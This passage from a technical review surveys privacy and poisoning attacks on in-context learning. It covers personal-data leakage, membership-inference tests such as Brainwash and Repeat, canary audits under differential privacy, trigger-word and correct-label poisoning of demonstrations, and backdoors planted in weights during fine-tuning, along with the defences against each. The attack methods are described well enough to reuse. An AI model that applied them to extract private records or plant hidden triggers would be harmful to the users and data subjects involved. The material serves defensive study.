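| Three examples of disclosing | Leaked every kind | Leaked every kind |

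GPT-4 went from leaking nothing to leaking every kind of personal data tested after three examples, although the instruction to protect the data was still in the prompt. It did not necessarily disclose the data every time, and it still leaked less than GPT-3.5. But a developer who tested it with only the instruction would have seen no leaks and might have trusted it with customers' records.

Three examples were enough here, while Wei and colleagues' In-Context Attack needed ten or more to have much effect on GPT-4. This is probably mainly because only the system prompt, not safety training, protected most of these details, since reading a phone number back to a user is often a good answer.

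The results for Social Security numbers fit this explanation. They were the hardest to extract from either model, and Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the models specifically to protect them. But the invented canary number was also harder to extract from both models than the invented canary code, and OpenAI is unlikely to have trained them to protect either. Digits seem to have been harder to extract than letters for some other reason.

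GPT-4's good record without examples also depended on wording. In a related test, Wang and colleagues told the models a secret about somebody, such as a divorce or a layoff, and asked whether they could pass it on. GPT-4 sometimes leaked the secret if the user had shared it "confidentially", but not if the user had shared it "in confidence". When asked whether it would be appropriate to tell the other person, neither model leaked anything in 100 runs. An instruction that works in one phrasing may therefore fail in another.

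### Newer and compressed models

The Enron test with five examples and a known domain is still in use. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) applied it to five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 families, to evaluate *BEAVER*, a method for bounding the probability of unwanted outputs. They combined prompts for 50 people with system prompts that pressed the model to disclose the address. On average, each model assigned about half of the probability to responses that contained an address from the Enron list.

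The result is similar to GPT-4's 48.2% and has the same weakness, because Wadhwa and colleagues didn't control for guessing either. Their scoring was also looser, since they counted any address on the list as a leak, not just the target's. A model that repeated one of its five examples would apparently have been counted as leaking too.

Model size had no clear effect on leakage, which is another reason to suspect guessing. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B leaked at almost the same rate, about 48%. In Huang and colleagues' test with original email text, where the models were clearly recalling some of the data, accuracy rose from 1.1% in the smallest GPT-Neo model to 8.8% in the largest. The comparison between Qwen and Llama is imperfect, since different companies trained them on different data.

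Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, used both tests to study compression, which makes a model cheaper to run. Their methods replace each large table of weights with two smaller ones whose product is close to the original. They tried six ways of compressing the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 base model, which had no training as a chat assistant.

Their Enron test used original email text and no examples. With 200 tokens, the uncompressed model completed 0.6% of the addresses, and the compressed versions completed between 0% and 0.24%. The drop looks larger in their paper's comparison because the figures it gives for the uncompressed model match those given elsewhere for a version fine-tuned on mathematics. The Llama 2 chat model of the same size completed none of the addresses and declined to give one 58% of the time.

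Compression had the opposite effect on data in the conversation, as the leakage rates show.

| Model | No examples | Examples of refusing | Examples of disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, uncompressed | 5.7% | 3.3% | 33.5% |
| Llama 2 13B, six compressed versions | 26% to 57% | 13% to 29% | 29% to 34% |
| Llama 2 7B, uncompressed | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Asante and colleagues attribute the increase to compression damaging the part of a model that produces refusals, but their own figures make this doubtful. With no examples, the uncompressed 13B model refused only 2.4% of the time, so compression had few refusals to remove. In about 92% of its responses, the model neither refused nor gave the right answer. With examples of refusing, one compressed version refused about as often as the original (49.0% compared with 49.3%) but leaked 23.6% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the original.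 Compression seems to have turned many failed answers into correct ones, but the experiment doesn't show why.

When given examples of disclosing, the 7B model leaked less than 1% of the time but refused only 0.2% of the time, so nearly all its answers were wrong. Testers therefore need to record refusals as well as leaks, as Asante and colleagues did, to distinguish a model that protects data from one that can't retrieve it.

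GPT-4 leaked the most personal data when the prompt included examples of disclosing it. Five of the six compressed models leaked more with no examples, and in one case leakage was 57% without them and 29% with them. A tester who tried only the disclosing examples would have seen almost no difference between the original model and the compressed ones, and would have missed a rise in leakage of at least 20 percentage points on direct questions, the most ordinary use of the model.

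## When the examples are the secret: membership tests and canary audits

Suppose an HIV clinic runs an assistant that sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine. Its fixed prompt contains six real messages as demonstrations, each with a nurse's label. In one, Mira Tolland asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her new tablets. She sent the same question to a pharmacist, who still has a copy. The message doesn't mention HIV, but if the pharmacist could find out that it is in the clinic's prompt, he would know that Mira is a patient there.

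This is membership inference. Unlike the testers in DecodingTrust, the pharmacist has no missing details to extract. Mira could also run the test for a benign purpose, to check whether a company had put her message in a prompt without asking.

Records in a prompt can be more exposed than records used for training. *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* (Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on GPT-2 XL, a small and old model. The model was either given four demonstrations in its prompt or fine-tuned on enough records to reach similar accuracy. The test scored each candidate record by the probability that the model assigned to the correct label, which tends to be higher for records in the prompt. When the test wrongly flagged only 1 in 1,000 absent records, it detected 22% of the demonstrations in a news-sorting task and 0.1% of the fine-tuning records. The gap was at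 least fivefold on all four tasks at this strict setting, though on one task it vanished when the test could wrongly flag 10% of absent records. A likely reason for the gap is that each demonstration had more influence, since fine-tuning needed between 16 and 5,536 records to match four demonstrations.

### Four tests that use only the answer's text

Hiding the probabilities blocks Duan and colleagues' test but not the four text-only tests of Wen and colleagues, who measured each by its accuracy advantage,

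Adv = 2 × (Acc − 0.5)

where Acc is the share of correct yes-or-no decisions. Guessing gives an advantage of 0 and a perfect test gives 1, so an advantage of 60% means that the tester is right 80% of the time. The table shows results for prompts with a single demonstration.

| Test | Sign that the record is in the prompt | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | The model labels the record correctly | 54.4% at best, on GPT-2 XL; near zero on GPT-3.5 |
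| Inquiry | The model answers yes when asked whether it has seen the record | 75.0% on LLaMA with news articles; near zero on GPT-3.5 |
| Repeat | Given the first few words, the model writes something close to the rest | Strong on all four models; usually the best test on GPT-2 XL and GPT-3.5 |
| Brainwash | The model is slow to adopt a wrong label that the tester keeps repeating | Nearly 100% in five of six cases on LLaMA and Vicuna |

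The Gap test fails on capable models because they label most records correctly whether or not they have seen them. Repeat and Inquiry need a service that returns free text. Brainwash also works on a service like the clinic's, which returns only a label. If Mira's message is in the prompt with its correct label, the model needs more repetitions of the wrong label before it switches. Wen and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the model's internal probabilities. The probability of the correct label fell more slowly for records in the prompt. An attacker can therefore use the number of repetitions in place of the confidence score that the service hides.

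On GPT-3.5, the only commercial model of the four, the best attack achieved an advantage of more than 60% on a set of short questions. Some later versions of GPT-3.5 resisted Brainwash better but were more vulnerable to Repeat, so safety did not steadily improve from version to version.

These figures come from trials in which half of the tested records were in the prompt, but in practice the share may be much smaller. Suppose the pharmacist has messages from 1,000 people, six of whom are in the clinic's prompt, and his test is right 80% of the time for both groups. He would correctly flag about five people and wrongly flag about 199, so a flag alone would be weak evidence that Mira is in the prompt. Researchers therefore also report how many records a test detects when its false positive rate (the share of absent records it wrongly flags) is at most 1%.

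### More demonstrations, different positions and simple defences

Adding demonstrations to a prompt makes each one harder to detect, but the protection is limited. Both Repeat and Brainwash worked best on prompts with one demonstration and became weaker as Wen and colleagues added up to five more. Detection fell more for the first demonstration than for the last. In prompts with six, those in the middle were sometimes the hardest to detect, although the differences could be small. In one test on GPT-3.5, the advantage was 27.6% for the first demonstration and 21.6% for the third. On a later version of GPT-3.5, even with 16 demonstrations, Brainwash had an advantage of 58.2% on the last and 45.6% on the first.

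Wen and colleagues also tried three defences, each of which covered only some of the tests:

- An instruction not to mention the examples weakened the Inquiry test on one dataset. It did little against Brainwash and sometimes made Repeat more effective.
- A second model that rewrote every answer weakened Repeat, which depends on close wording. It can't help when the answer is a single label.
- Artificial demonstrations, generated from the private ones with differential privacy, reduced Repeat almost to guessing. Brainwash kept an advantage of 22.8%.

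With all three in place, the advantage of a test that combined Repeat and Brainwash fell from 59% to 11%. But the artificial demonstrations were close to gibberish and would teach a clinic's assistant very little about urgent messages.

### How a canary audit works

Wen and colleagues picked their records at random from public datasets, so their averages describe typical records. A clinic also has to protect its most unusual patient. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, designed an audit for the worst case, using a canary, which is an artificial record that the model can easily recognise. The audit runs as follows:

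1. The auditor makes a canary and fixes a query about it. The most reliable canary overall was a random string of 64 letters and digits.
2. A coin toss decides whether the canary replaces one of the real demonstrations.
3. The auditor, who doesn't know the result of the toss, sends the query. It should produce one answer if the canary is in the prompt and a different one if it isn't.
4. From the output, the auditor guesses whether the canary was there.
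5. The auditor repeats the procedure, usually about 100 times, and compares the guesses with the coin tosses.

Two rates summarise the result. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the canary in which the auditor guessed "present". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of runs without the canary in which the auditor guessed "present".

Differential privacy connects these rates to a formal promise. Let M be the whole system, including the model and any defence, and let D₁ and D₂ be two sets of records that differ in one record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

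P[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means swapping one record hardly changes what the system is likely to output. The term δ is a tiny allowance for failure, which the rest of the calculation leaves out.

Now let S be all the outputs that lead the auditor to guess "present". With the canary in the prompt, the probability of such an output is TPR, and without it the probability is FPR, so TPR can be at most e^ε times FPR. The same reasoning for the outputs that lead to "absent" shows that 1 − FPR can be at most e^ε times 1 − TPR. Solving both for ε gives

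ε ≥ max{ ln(TPR/FPR), ln((1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)) }

With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, the first term is ln 8 = 2.08 and the second is ln 4.5 = 1.50, so ε must be at least 2.08. A developer who promised ε = 1 would have made a mistake somewhere. A promise of ε = 3 might be right, but the audit can't confirm it, because a better query might have produced a higher bound.

### Sampling error in the bound

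The value 2.08 is calculated as if the two rates were exact, but they are estimated from a limited number of runs. In 100 runs, about 50 would contain the canary and 50 would not, so the rates might come from 40 correct detections and 5 false alarms. The 95% confidence intervals are then 0.663 to 0.900 for the TPR and 0.033 to 0.218 for the FPR. Using the lower end for the TPR and the upper end for the FPR gives a cautious bound of ln(0.663/0.218), or 1.11, which still narrowly refutes a claim of ε = 1. With the same rates in 1,000 runs, the cautious bound rises to about 1.77.

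The problem is worst when errors are rare. If the auditor raises no false alarms in 50 runs, the formula divides by zero and returns an infinite ε, even though the actual false positive rate could be as high as 7%.

Choi and colleagues put the observed rates into the formula without allowing for sampling error. Their audits also often scored above 50% accuracy at ε = 0, where the private examples never enter the prompt. They attribute this to random variation, which more runs would reduce, but random variation alone should produce scores below 50% about as often as above it. They also chose the cut-off between "present" and "absent" that gave the highest accuracy, which would raise the scores. Small amounts of measured leakage in these experiments may therefore be noise.

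### The audit and the GPT-5 filter

Choi and colleagues audited Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1 with several defences that carry no formal guarantee. In the strongest defence, GPT-5 read the prompt and the model's answer, and the system returned "None" if any examples seemed to have leaked into the answer. An attack that demanded all the examples failed against this filter, leaving the auditor's accuracy near 50%, but the canary query still revealed whether the canary was present. The audit's main finding was full leakage for every defence and every model, which is too large an effect to be sampling error.

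The filter missed it because the answer to the canary query is a single label with no private text. In the clinic, such a filter would block an answer that quoted Mira's message but would let "urgent" through, and that label might be all the pharmacist needs to tell that her message is in the prompt. A developer who tests only for extraction could therefore conclude that the prompt is safe even though anyone with a copy of a record can check whether the prompt contains it.

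Comparing the canary audit with the extraction attack is a little uneven, because extraction is much harder. An extraction attack has to produce text the attacker has never seen, while the audit confirms a guess about text the auditor wrote. Full leakage in the audit therefore does not mean that a stranger could read the clinic's examples.

### Whether a canary overstates ordinary risk

A canary audit probably overstates how much a prompt leaks about a typical record. The canary is a random string that resembles nothing else in the prompt, and Choi and colleagues paired it with a label that the model would seldom choose by default. Mira's question about ibuprofen looks like many other patients' questions, and a capable model would label it correctly without having seen it. The auditor also optimises the query for one known string.

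Still, undefended prompts leak ordinary records too. Wen and colleagues used no canaries and reached an advantage close to 100% in several cases, so canaries could not have overstated the leakage by much there. The difference between canaries and ordinary records matters more once a defence is in place, because the defence may hide typical records well and unusual ones badly. A patient with a rare disease or an unusual way of writing is closer to the canary than to the average, and privacy law and medical ethics protect such patients too. Differential privacy is also a guarantee about every possible record, so the only fair way to test it is to look for the record it protects worst.

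An audit can also understate the risk. On Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy of Choi and colleagues' audit stayed between 50% and 53%, even when the defence added no noise. They suspect the small model couldn't follow the query reliably. Wen and colleagues' Brainwash test was almost perfect on a LLaMA model of similar size, though it used one demonstration and no defence. A result near 50% on a small model may therefore mean the audit failed, so a clinic shouldn't take it as evidence of safety.

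### Noisy voting over separate groups

Most defences with a formal guarantee work by voting. The system divides the private records into non-overlapping groups and builds a separate prompt from each. The model answers the question once per prompt, and the system counts the answers, adds random noise to each count and returns the answer with the highest noisy count. Each record is in only one group, so replacing it can change at most one vote, and the noise is large enough to make that change hard to notice.

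Suppose the clinic has ten groups, and seven vote "urgent" while three vote "routine". Replacing Mira's message would switch one "urgent" vote to "routine", making the counts six and four. If the system adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each count, it answers "routine" 17% of the time with Mira's message and 32% without it. These probabilities differ by a factor of 1.84, which is e^0.61, so the pharmacist learns little from one answer. The promised ε would be higher than 0.61, since it has to hold for every possible pair of vote counts. The noise also makes the assistant give the minority answer about one time in six, even with a clear majority of seven to three.

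Grouping prompts without adding noise preserves accuracy much better. When Duan and colleagues combined the votes of 50 prompts, their membership test did little better than guessing. Average accuracy on the news task rose from 73% for a single prompt to 79% for the vote, because voting corrected some of the individual prompts' mistakes. But this defence doesn't guarantee privacy in unusual cases, such as when a single record breaks a tied vote.

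The protection the noise gives depends heavily on ε. When a record is equally likely to be present or absent, no test can be right more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, again ignoring δ. The table compares this limit with the ε that Choi and colleagues measured across three large models and four datasets.

| Promised ε | Highest accuracy the promise allows | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 to 0.87 |
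| 2 | 88% | 0.91 to 1.23 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.41 to 1.72 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1.95 to 2.16 |
| No noise | 100% | 2.18 to 2.81 |

Brainwash still had a 22.8% advantage against Wen and colleagues' artificial demonstrations. This corresponds to an accuracy of 61.4%, which is within the limit for any guarantee with ε of 0.47 or more, so the leak could occur even with such a guarantee working correctly.

Measured leakage rose with the promised ε and never exceeded it, as it should if the defences work. At higher values of ε, it was far below the promised limit. This is partly because Choi and colleagues fixed the FPR at 0.1, so the first term of the formula can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30. They think the grouping also hides the canary, since measured leakage came close to the limit when they used a single group. If so, the promised limits are too pessimistic at high ε, although a stronger audit might narrow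 the gap.

These audits examined the noisy vote counts, while a customer would see only the winning label. The label is computed from the counts, so it can't reveal more than they do and will often reveal less. *SnapAudit* (2025) describes another audit of this kind, which records the votes with and without a canary and compares the measured ε with the promised one. It uses simulation, adding fresh noise to the recorded votes. This should help with sampling error, because adding noise takes almost no computation, while collecting new votes requires more calls to the model.

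### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Noise causes some of the mistakes, but accuracy is also lower because each prompt contains only a few of the examples. In Choi and colleagues' tests of voting, 20 examples were split into ten groups of two. Accuracy rose quickly up to a measured ε of about 0.4 and then levelled off. Even without noise, it stayed below that of an ordinary prompt with all 20 examples.

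Written answers were harder still. For these, the system converts each group's answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists and adds noise. It then returns whichever of several answers, written without any private examples, is closest to the noisy average. The private examples therefore affect only which of these answers is returned. Loosening the privacy guarantee barely improved the results.

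Some models predict the label of a new table row from labelled examples in the prompt, such as patients' measurements with a diagnosis for each. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) showed that these example rows can leak. At a false positive rate of 1%, a tester who saw only the predicted labels detected 1.4% of the rows that were present, hardly better than guessing. One who saw the model's probabilities detected 9.9%. Testers who could also add mislabelled rows to the prompt detected 29.7% from labels alone and 75.4% from probabilities. That access is unusual, but a service that accepts contributions from the public might allow it.

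In three large datasets, with 38,000 to 49,000 records each, a tester with access to probabilities still detected 3.8% to 10.4% of the rows at the same false positive rate.

Their defence, TabPATE, uses noisy voting once, to label invented rows. These rows replace the private ones in the prompt, so later questions use no more of the privacy budget. An older method, PromptPATE, does the same with real unlabelled rows that are already public. The table gives balanced accuracy over five datasets, which averages the accuracy for each class. Balanced accuracy was 76.7% without privacy protection, and guessing would score 50%.

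| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy vote on every question | 52.6% | 61.3% |
| PromptPATE, with public rows | 61.3% | 68.6% |
| TabPATE, with invented rows | 55.6% | 71.2% |

The strict guarantee removes most of what the model had learned from the examples. At ε = 10 the loss looks modest, but the table's TabPATE figures may be unreliable. In the paper's separate results for the five datasets, TabPATE with its stated default setting averages 62.0% at ε = 1 and 64.5% at ε = 10. For the other two methods, the separate results closely match the table. If 64.5% is the right figure for ε = 10, PromptPATE is still the better choice for anyone with suitable public rows.

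Wahdany and colleagues also attacked the protected prompts on a dataset of credit applicants, and did little better than chance at either value of ε. The guarantee at ε = 10 would allow a nearly perfect attack, so it can't be the only reason the attack did so poorly at that setting. They tested for ordinary rows, and a canary might have been easier to find.

### Examples that the service looks up

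The clinic's prompt never changes, but many services choose new demonstrations for each question by searching a database for the most similar records. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, studied how this affects privacy. If a service picks one demonstration at random from 19,000 records, Mira's record has a 1 in 19,000 chance of being in the prompt when a tester asks about it. If the service searches for similar records, the question itself brings Mira's record into the prompt. Even a paraphrase will usually do this, since the search compares meanings.

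In one of their tests, the tester asks a question about a passage but supplies only the beginning. If the answer comes later in the passage, the model should be unable to give it unless the search has found the full passage and added it as a demonstration. A correct answer therefore suggests that the passage is in the database. The other test uses a second model, run by the tester, to estimate the hidden probabilities.

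With paraphrased passages and the small model Gemma-1.1-2B, the incomplete-passage test detected between 12% and 27% of the records present, depending on the dataset, at a false positive rate of 1%. On the larger Gemma-7B, the same test was close to guessing when it used every available portion of the passage. The test with a second model remained effective on Gemma-7B, but it requires users to control the format of the prompt. A service can prevent that by accepting the passage and the question separately and assembling the prompt itself.

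Voting also helped here. The service asked the model the same question in several prompts, each with different demonstrations, then collected the most frequent words from the answers and had the model write a final answer from them. With exact passages from one dataset, using five such prompts reduced the incomplete-passage test's AUC from 0.87 to 0.54. AUC is the probability that a test scores a random record that is present higher than a random one that is absent, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. This version of voting adds no noise and does not guarantee privacy.

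A formal privacy guarantee is harder to provide when the service searches for relevant examples. Many private methods choose examples at random, and part of the protection comes from the chance that any given record is left out of the prompt. A search removes that chance because the same question retrieves the same record every time. The pharmacist could ask about Mira's message repeatedly, and each answer would use up more of the privacy budget. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that existing methods would either quickly lose their privacy protection or need so much noise that the better examples would no longer be worth having.

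## Corrupted examples that change a model's answers

Suppose a film website uses a language model to sort readers' reviews into positive and negative. Each prompt contains some labelled reviews followed by a new one. If outsiders can edit the file that supplies the labelled reviews, they can influence how the model sorts every later review. A studio might want negative reviews of its films to count as positive, while a competitor might want the sorting to fail. Researchers have tested both kinds of sabotage, mostly with SST-2, a public set of sentences from film reviews.

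### A trigger word that means "positive"

Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 16 labelled reviews, some of which contained the trigger "cf" at random places and were labelled "positive". They built the set of reviews in three ways. For each, the table gives the clean accuracy and the attack success rate on negative reviews containing "cf".

| Set | Reviews without "cf" | Reviews with "cf", all labelled positive | GPT-3.5: success / clean accuracy | GPT-4: success / clean accuracy |
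|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 8 random reviews, true labels | 8 random reviews | 17% / 92% | 11% / 96% |
| Negative only | 8 negative reviews, true labels | 8 negative reviews | 30% / 87% | 89% / 95% |
| All triggered | None | 16 random reviews | 55% / 76% | 71% / 94% |

GPT-4's success rate was 11% with the mixed set and 89% with the negative-only set, although both contain the same number of triggered reviews. The difference is probably due to how many labels only the trigger can explain. In the mixed set, about half of the triggered reviews are positive anyway, so their labels are correct and give little evidence about "cf". Classifying every review by content alone would match about 12 of the 16 labels, and the other four could be treated as mistakes. In the negative-only set, all 16 reviews are negative, so classifying by content matches only eight labels, and only the trigger can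 account for the "positive" ones.

The 11% is close to no effect, because a model with 96% clean accuracy already gets about 4% of reviews wrong, and a stray token may cause a few more errors.

The all-triggered set also has about eight reviews whose labels contradict their content, but it has no untriggered reviews for comparison. The rule "always answer positive" therefore fits it as well as the attacker's rule does, and GPT-3.5 may have partly adopted the simpler rule. Its accuracy on clean reviews fell to 76%. If half of those reviews were negative and it made all its mistakes on them, it called 48% of the negative reviews positive without any trigger, so "cf" might account for only 7 of the 55 points. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives at most 12%, so most of its 71% came from the trigger.

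Wang and colleagues also tried other triggers. On GPT-4, the sentence "I watch this 3D movie" worked even better than "cf", succeeding 97% of the time in the negative-only set. Subtler triggers worked less well, and were most effective when all 16 reviews had them. In that setting, a fixed grammatical structure succeeded 46% of the time on GPT-4, and a Biblical style 54%.

Results varied a lot between runs with different reviews in the prompt. In one test on GPT-4 with the negative-only set, adding a single "cf" to the end of each review had an average attack success rate of 67%, with a standard deviation of 51 points. Three runs at 96%, 97% and 8% would produce those figures. The attack seems to have worked almost completely in some runs and hardly at all in others.

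### Stating the rule, and the order of the examples

Attacks using the mixed set succeeded more often when Wang and colleagues also wrote the attacker's rule into the task description, telling the model which word was the trigger and which label to produce. The attack success rate on GPT-4 rose from 11% to 100%, while the model's clean accuracy stayed at 95%. On GPT-3.5, the success rate rose only from 17% to 35%.

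Writing the instructions requires more access than editing a file of examples. An attacker who has that access hardly needs the examples, and the 100% result mainly shows that GPT-4 could follow two instructions at once. The result matters most for ready-made assistants published by strangers, because the publisher writes the instructions and the user may never see them.

The effect of order is uncertain because the DecodingTrust paper's text and table contradict each other. In the negative-only set, Wang and colleagues put the eight triggered reviews either before or after the eight ordinary ones. According to the text, the triggered reviews were more effective at the end, next to the new review. In the table, the attack succeeded more often with them at the start, at 62% versus 6% for GPT-3.5 and 86% versus 45% for GPT-4.

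Swapping the table's two column headings would make the text correct for both models, so the most likely explanation is a labelling mistake. The swapped results would also fit models' general tendency to follow the later of two conflicting lines. Still, developers shouldn't rely on this experiment when deciding where to put trusted examples.

### Poison with correct labels

An editor checking the website's file might notice a scathing review labeled "positive". Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, tested an attack called ICLAttack that leaves every label correct. They added the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" to the end of some negative reviews, still labeled "negative". They then added the same sentence to positive reviews and counted how often the model called them negative.

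Another version changes the template, which is the fixed wording around each review and its label, but not the reviews themselves. The attacker uses an unusual template for some negative examples and for the user's question. The attacker must therefore control how the website formats new questions, but users don't have to type anything unusual.

The table shows results on SST-2 for some of the open models. The clean accuracies are for the version with the added sentence.

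| Model | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attacked | Success, added sentence | Success, changed template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89% | 88% | 99% | 95% |
| MPT-7B | 89% | 92% | 99.7% | 96% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 89% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| OPT-30B | 94% | 94% | 85% | 90% |
| OPT-66B | 93% | 93% | 98% | 82% |
| Falcon-180B | 93% | 95% | 87% | 81% |

These rates are surprisingly high. A model can predict every label in the prompt from the content of the reviews, without using the trigger, so the attack should have been even weaker than DecodingTrust's mixed set was on GPT-4.

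Perhaps these models copy nearby text more readily than GPT-4 does. On OPT-6.7B, the added sentence succeeded 99.8% of the time at the end of the review, 36% at the beginning and 20% at random positions. A sentence at the end comes right before the label, so a model that repeats whatever followed the same words earlier would answer "negative". Wang and colleagues found that "cf" worked best at the beginning of the review, but their GPT-4 result is unreliable because it varied widely between runs.

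Other experiments in DecodingTrust suggest that correct labels did protect GPT-4 to some extent. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether one sentence follows from another, and gave it correctly labelled examples that were misleading as a whole because a certain sentence pattern always had the same answer. On four of six patterns, GPT-4 was right at least 99% of the time whichever answer the examples favoured. It did badly on sentences such as "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted", from which it doesn't follow that the tourists shouted. Its accuracy on these was 58% with no examples, 67% when the examples all had the answer "follows" and 51% when they all had the answer "does not follow". In the last case, it answered "does not follow" to almost every question.

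The ICLAttack results also lack a basic control, because Zhao and colleagues don't report the success rate for reviews that contain the added sentence when the examples are clean. "I watched this 3D movie" is a flat ending for an enthusiastic review, and it may make some models more likely to answer "negative" even without poisoning.

The perfect scores on OLID, a set of tweets labelled "offensive" or "not offensive", need even more caution. ICLAttack succeeded 100% of the time on all five OPT models with up to 30 billion weights. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 858 tweets, of which 239 did not have the attacker's chosen label. A model that gave every tweet that label would be right about the other 619, an accuracy of 72.1%, and the attack would appear to succeed every time. Before any attack, the smallest OPT model had an accuracy of 72.14%, and the next three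 had between 72.8% and 73.5%. These four models may already have been giving nearly every tweet the attacker's label. The film reviews don't have this problem, because their two labels are about equally common and the unattacked models sorted most reviews correctly.

Most of the defences that Zhao and colleagues tried did little. They tested them on SST-2 with the five smaller OPT models, where the added sentence succeeded 94% of the time on average:

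- Deleting words that look out of place lowered the rate to 87%. Nearly all of that drop came from OPT-30B, and every word in the trigger sentence looks normal.
- Translating the text into another language and back left it at 94%, probably because the sentence survives translation.
- Rewriting the text with a different grammatical structure lowered it to 68%, but also cost 13 points of clean accuracy.
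- Adding an instruction to judge without bias made no difference.

### Poison that lowers accuracy

The competitor who only wants the website's sorting to fail doesn't need a trigger. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that keeps every label and makes small changes to the text of the examples. It replaces up to five words with synonyms, replaces up to five characters, or adds up to five tokens at the end. A program chooses the changes that most disturb the model's internal state just before it answers.

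With five altered examples in the prompt, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on film reviews fell from 88.6% to 18.5% with synonyms, 26.8% with changed characters and 20.4% with added tokens. GPT-J-6B's accuracy fell from 85.4% to as low as 11.4%. Random labels lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy only to 82.1%, in line with earlier work in which scrambled answers had little effect.

Accuracies this low are odd for a task with two answers, because a model that had learned nothing from the examples could guess and be right about half the time. To score 18.5%, a model must either systematically reverse the labels or often produce something that isn't a label. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two, but the difference matters to the website, because reversed labels could go unnoticed for months while nonsense would be noticed at once.

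These figures assume that the attacker has altered every example in the pool from which the prompt's five examples are drawn. He and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B with only part of the pool altered. Its accuracy on film reviews fell by about 7 points when 10% of the pool was altered and by about 15 points when 20% was.

A small share of bad examples can have this large an effect because each prompt uses several examples from the pool. If 10% of the pool is bad, a prompt with five examples has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of containing at least one bad one. If only those prompts were affected, their scores fell by about 17 points on average. The same danger applies to services that look up examples in a database and to agents that reuse records of their own past tasks.

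One possible defence is to reject examples whose text is unusually unlikely. Average negative log-likelihood per token, which is higher for less likely text, was 5.5 for ordinary film reviews, 6.7 after synonym replacement, 7.5 after character changes and 7.8 with added tokens. The difference between ordinary reviews and those with synonyms replaced is no larger than the uncertainty He and colleagues report for these averages, so a filter strict enough to catch synonym replacement would probably also reject many ordinary reviews.

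Having GPT-4 paraphrase the examples worked better. It restored Llama-2-7B's accuracy to 80% when the examples had been corrupted with added tokens, 60% with changed characters and 52% with synonyms. Paraphrasing easily removes stray tokens, but a plausible synonym isn't an obvious error to correct. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.1% when the examples were unaltered.

### Poison in the model's weights

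The website can fix a poisoned prompt by deleting the bad examples, and the model behaves normally from the next request on. If the model's weights were poisoned during training, it can still give the attacker's answer even when the prompt has no bad examples. This kind of attacker doesn't need access to any prompt, but has to train the model or get bad data into someone else's training.

Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, studied what a dishonest model provider could do. They fine-tuned three open models with 1.3 to 6 billion weights to give a fixed answer whenever a trigger word appeared. They kept the weights close to their original values to preserve the models' other abilities. They then tested the models with prompts containing four clean examples.

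The clean examples did not reliably protect the user. On film reviews, the trigger succeeded 48% of the time on the smallest model, 99% on the middle one and 100% on the largest. Kandpal and colleagues had used only one prompt format in training, with the labels "positive" and "negative", but on the 6-billion-weight model the trigger worked more than 90% of the time in all 12 unfamiliar formats, including some that asked for a star rating or whether to recommend the film. Prompts that gave higher accuracy also tended to make the trigger more effective, so a user who tried several prompts and kept the most accurate would probably make the problem worse.

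The attack was less successful on other tasks. When the models sorted encyclopedia articles into 14 categories, the trigger succeeded only 2% and 9% of the time on the two smaller models but 81% on the largest. The attack also had side effects that a user might notice. Planting the film-review trigger in the largest model lowered its German-to-English translation score from 28.5 to 11.8 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

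A user who has the model's weights can often remove this kind of poison with a little extra training. Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned 2.7-billion-weight model on ordinary text for 500 steps, compared with 400,000 in its original training. Fine-tuning on a collection of books cut the trigger's success rate from 97% to 6%, the same as before the poisoning, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles cut it only to 37%. Users who can only send prompts to a company's model can't do this.

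An outsider may also be able to poison the weights without handling the model. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, considered developers who collect training examples from the public. They added bad examples to an open model's training data to make it classify any text mentioning James Bond as positive. With as few as 100 bad examples, the trigger worked across tasks not in the training data, including detecting insults and hate speech. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. The attack worked even though each prompt included two clean examples.

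Filtering out the training examples that were hardest for the model to fit removed many of the poisoned ones, but also some good data. As with poisoned prompts, the attacker can use wrong labels, which have a stronger effect, or correct labels, which a human checker is less likely to notice.

### Clean demonstrations as a defence

Mo, Xu and colleagues, in *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, proposed a defence for customers who can't inspect or retrain a model. For each question, the customer retrieves relevant examples from a trusted pool and puts them in the prompt. They found this worked best when each example also gave a reason for its answer. The reasons direct the model to the content of the review, and the trigger is irrelevant to an answer based on that content.

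The clean examples in Kandpal and colleagues' prompts gave much less protection, possibly because they were not chosen to suit each question and contained only labels.

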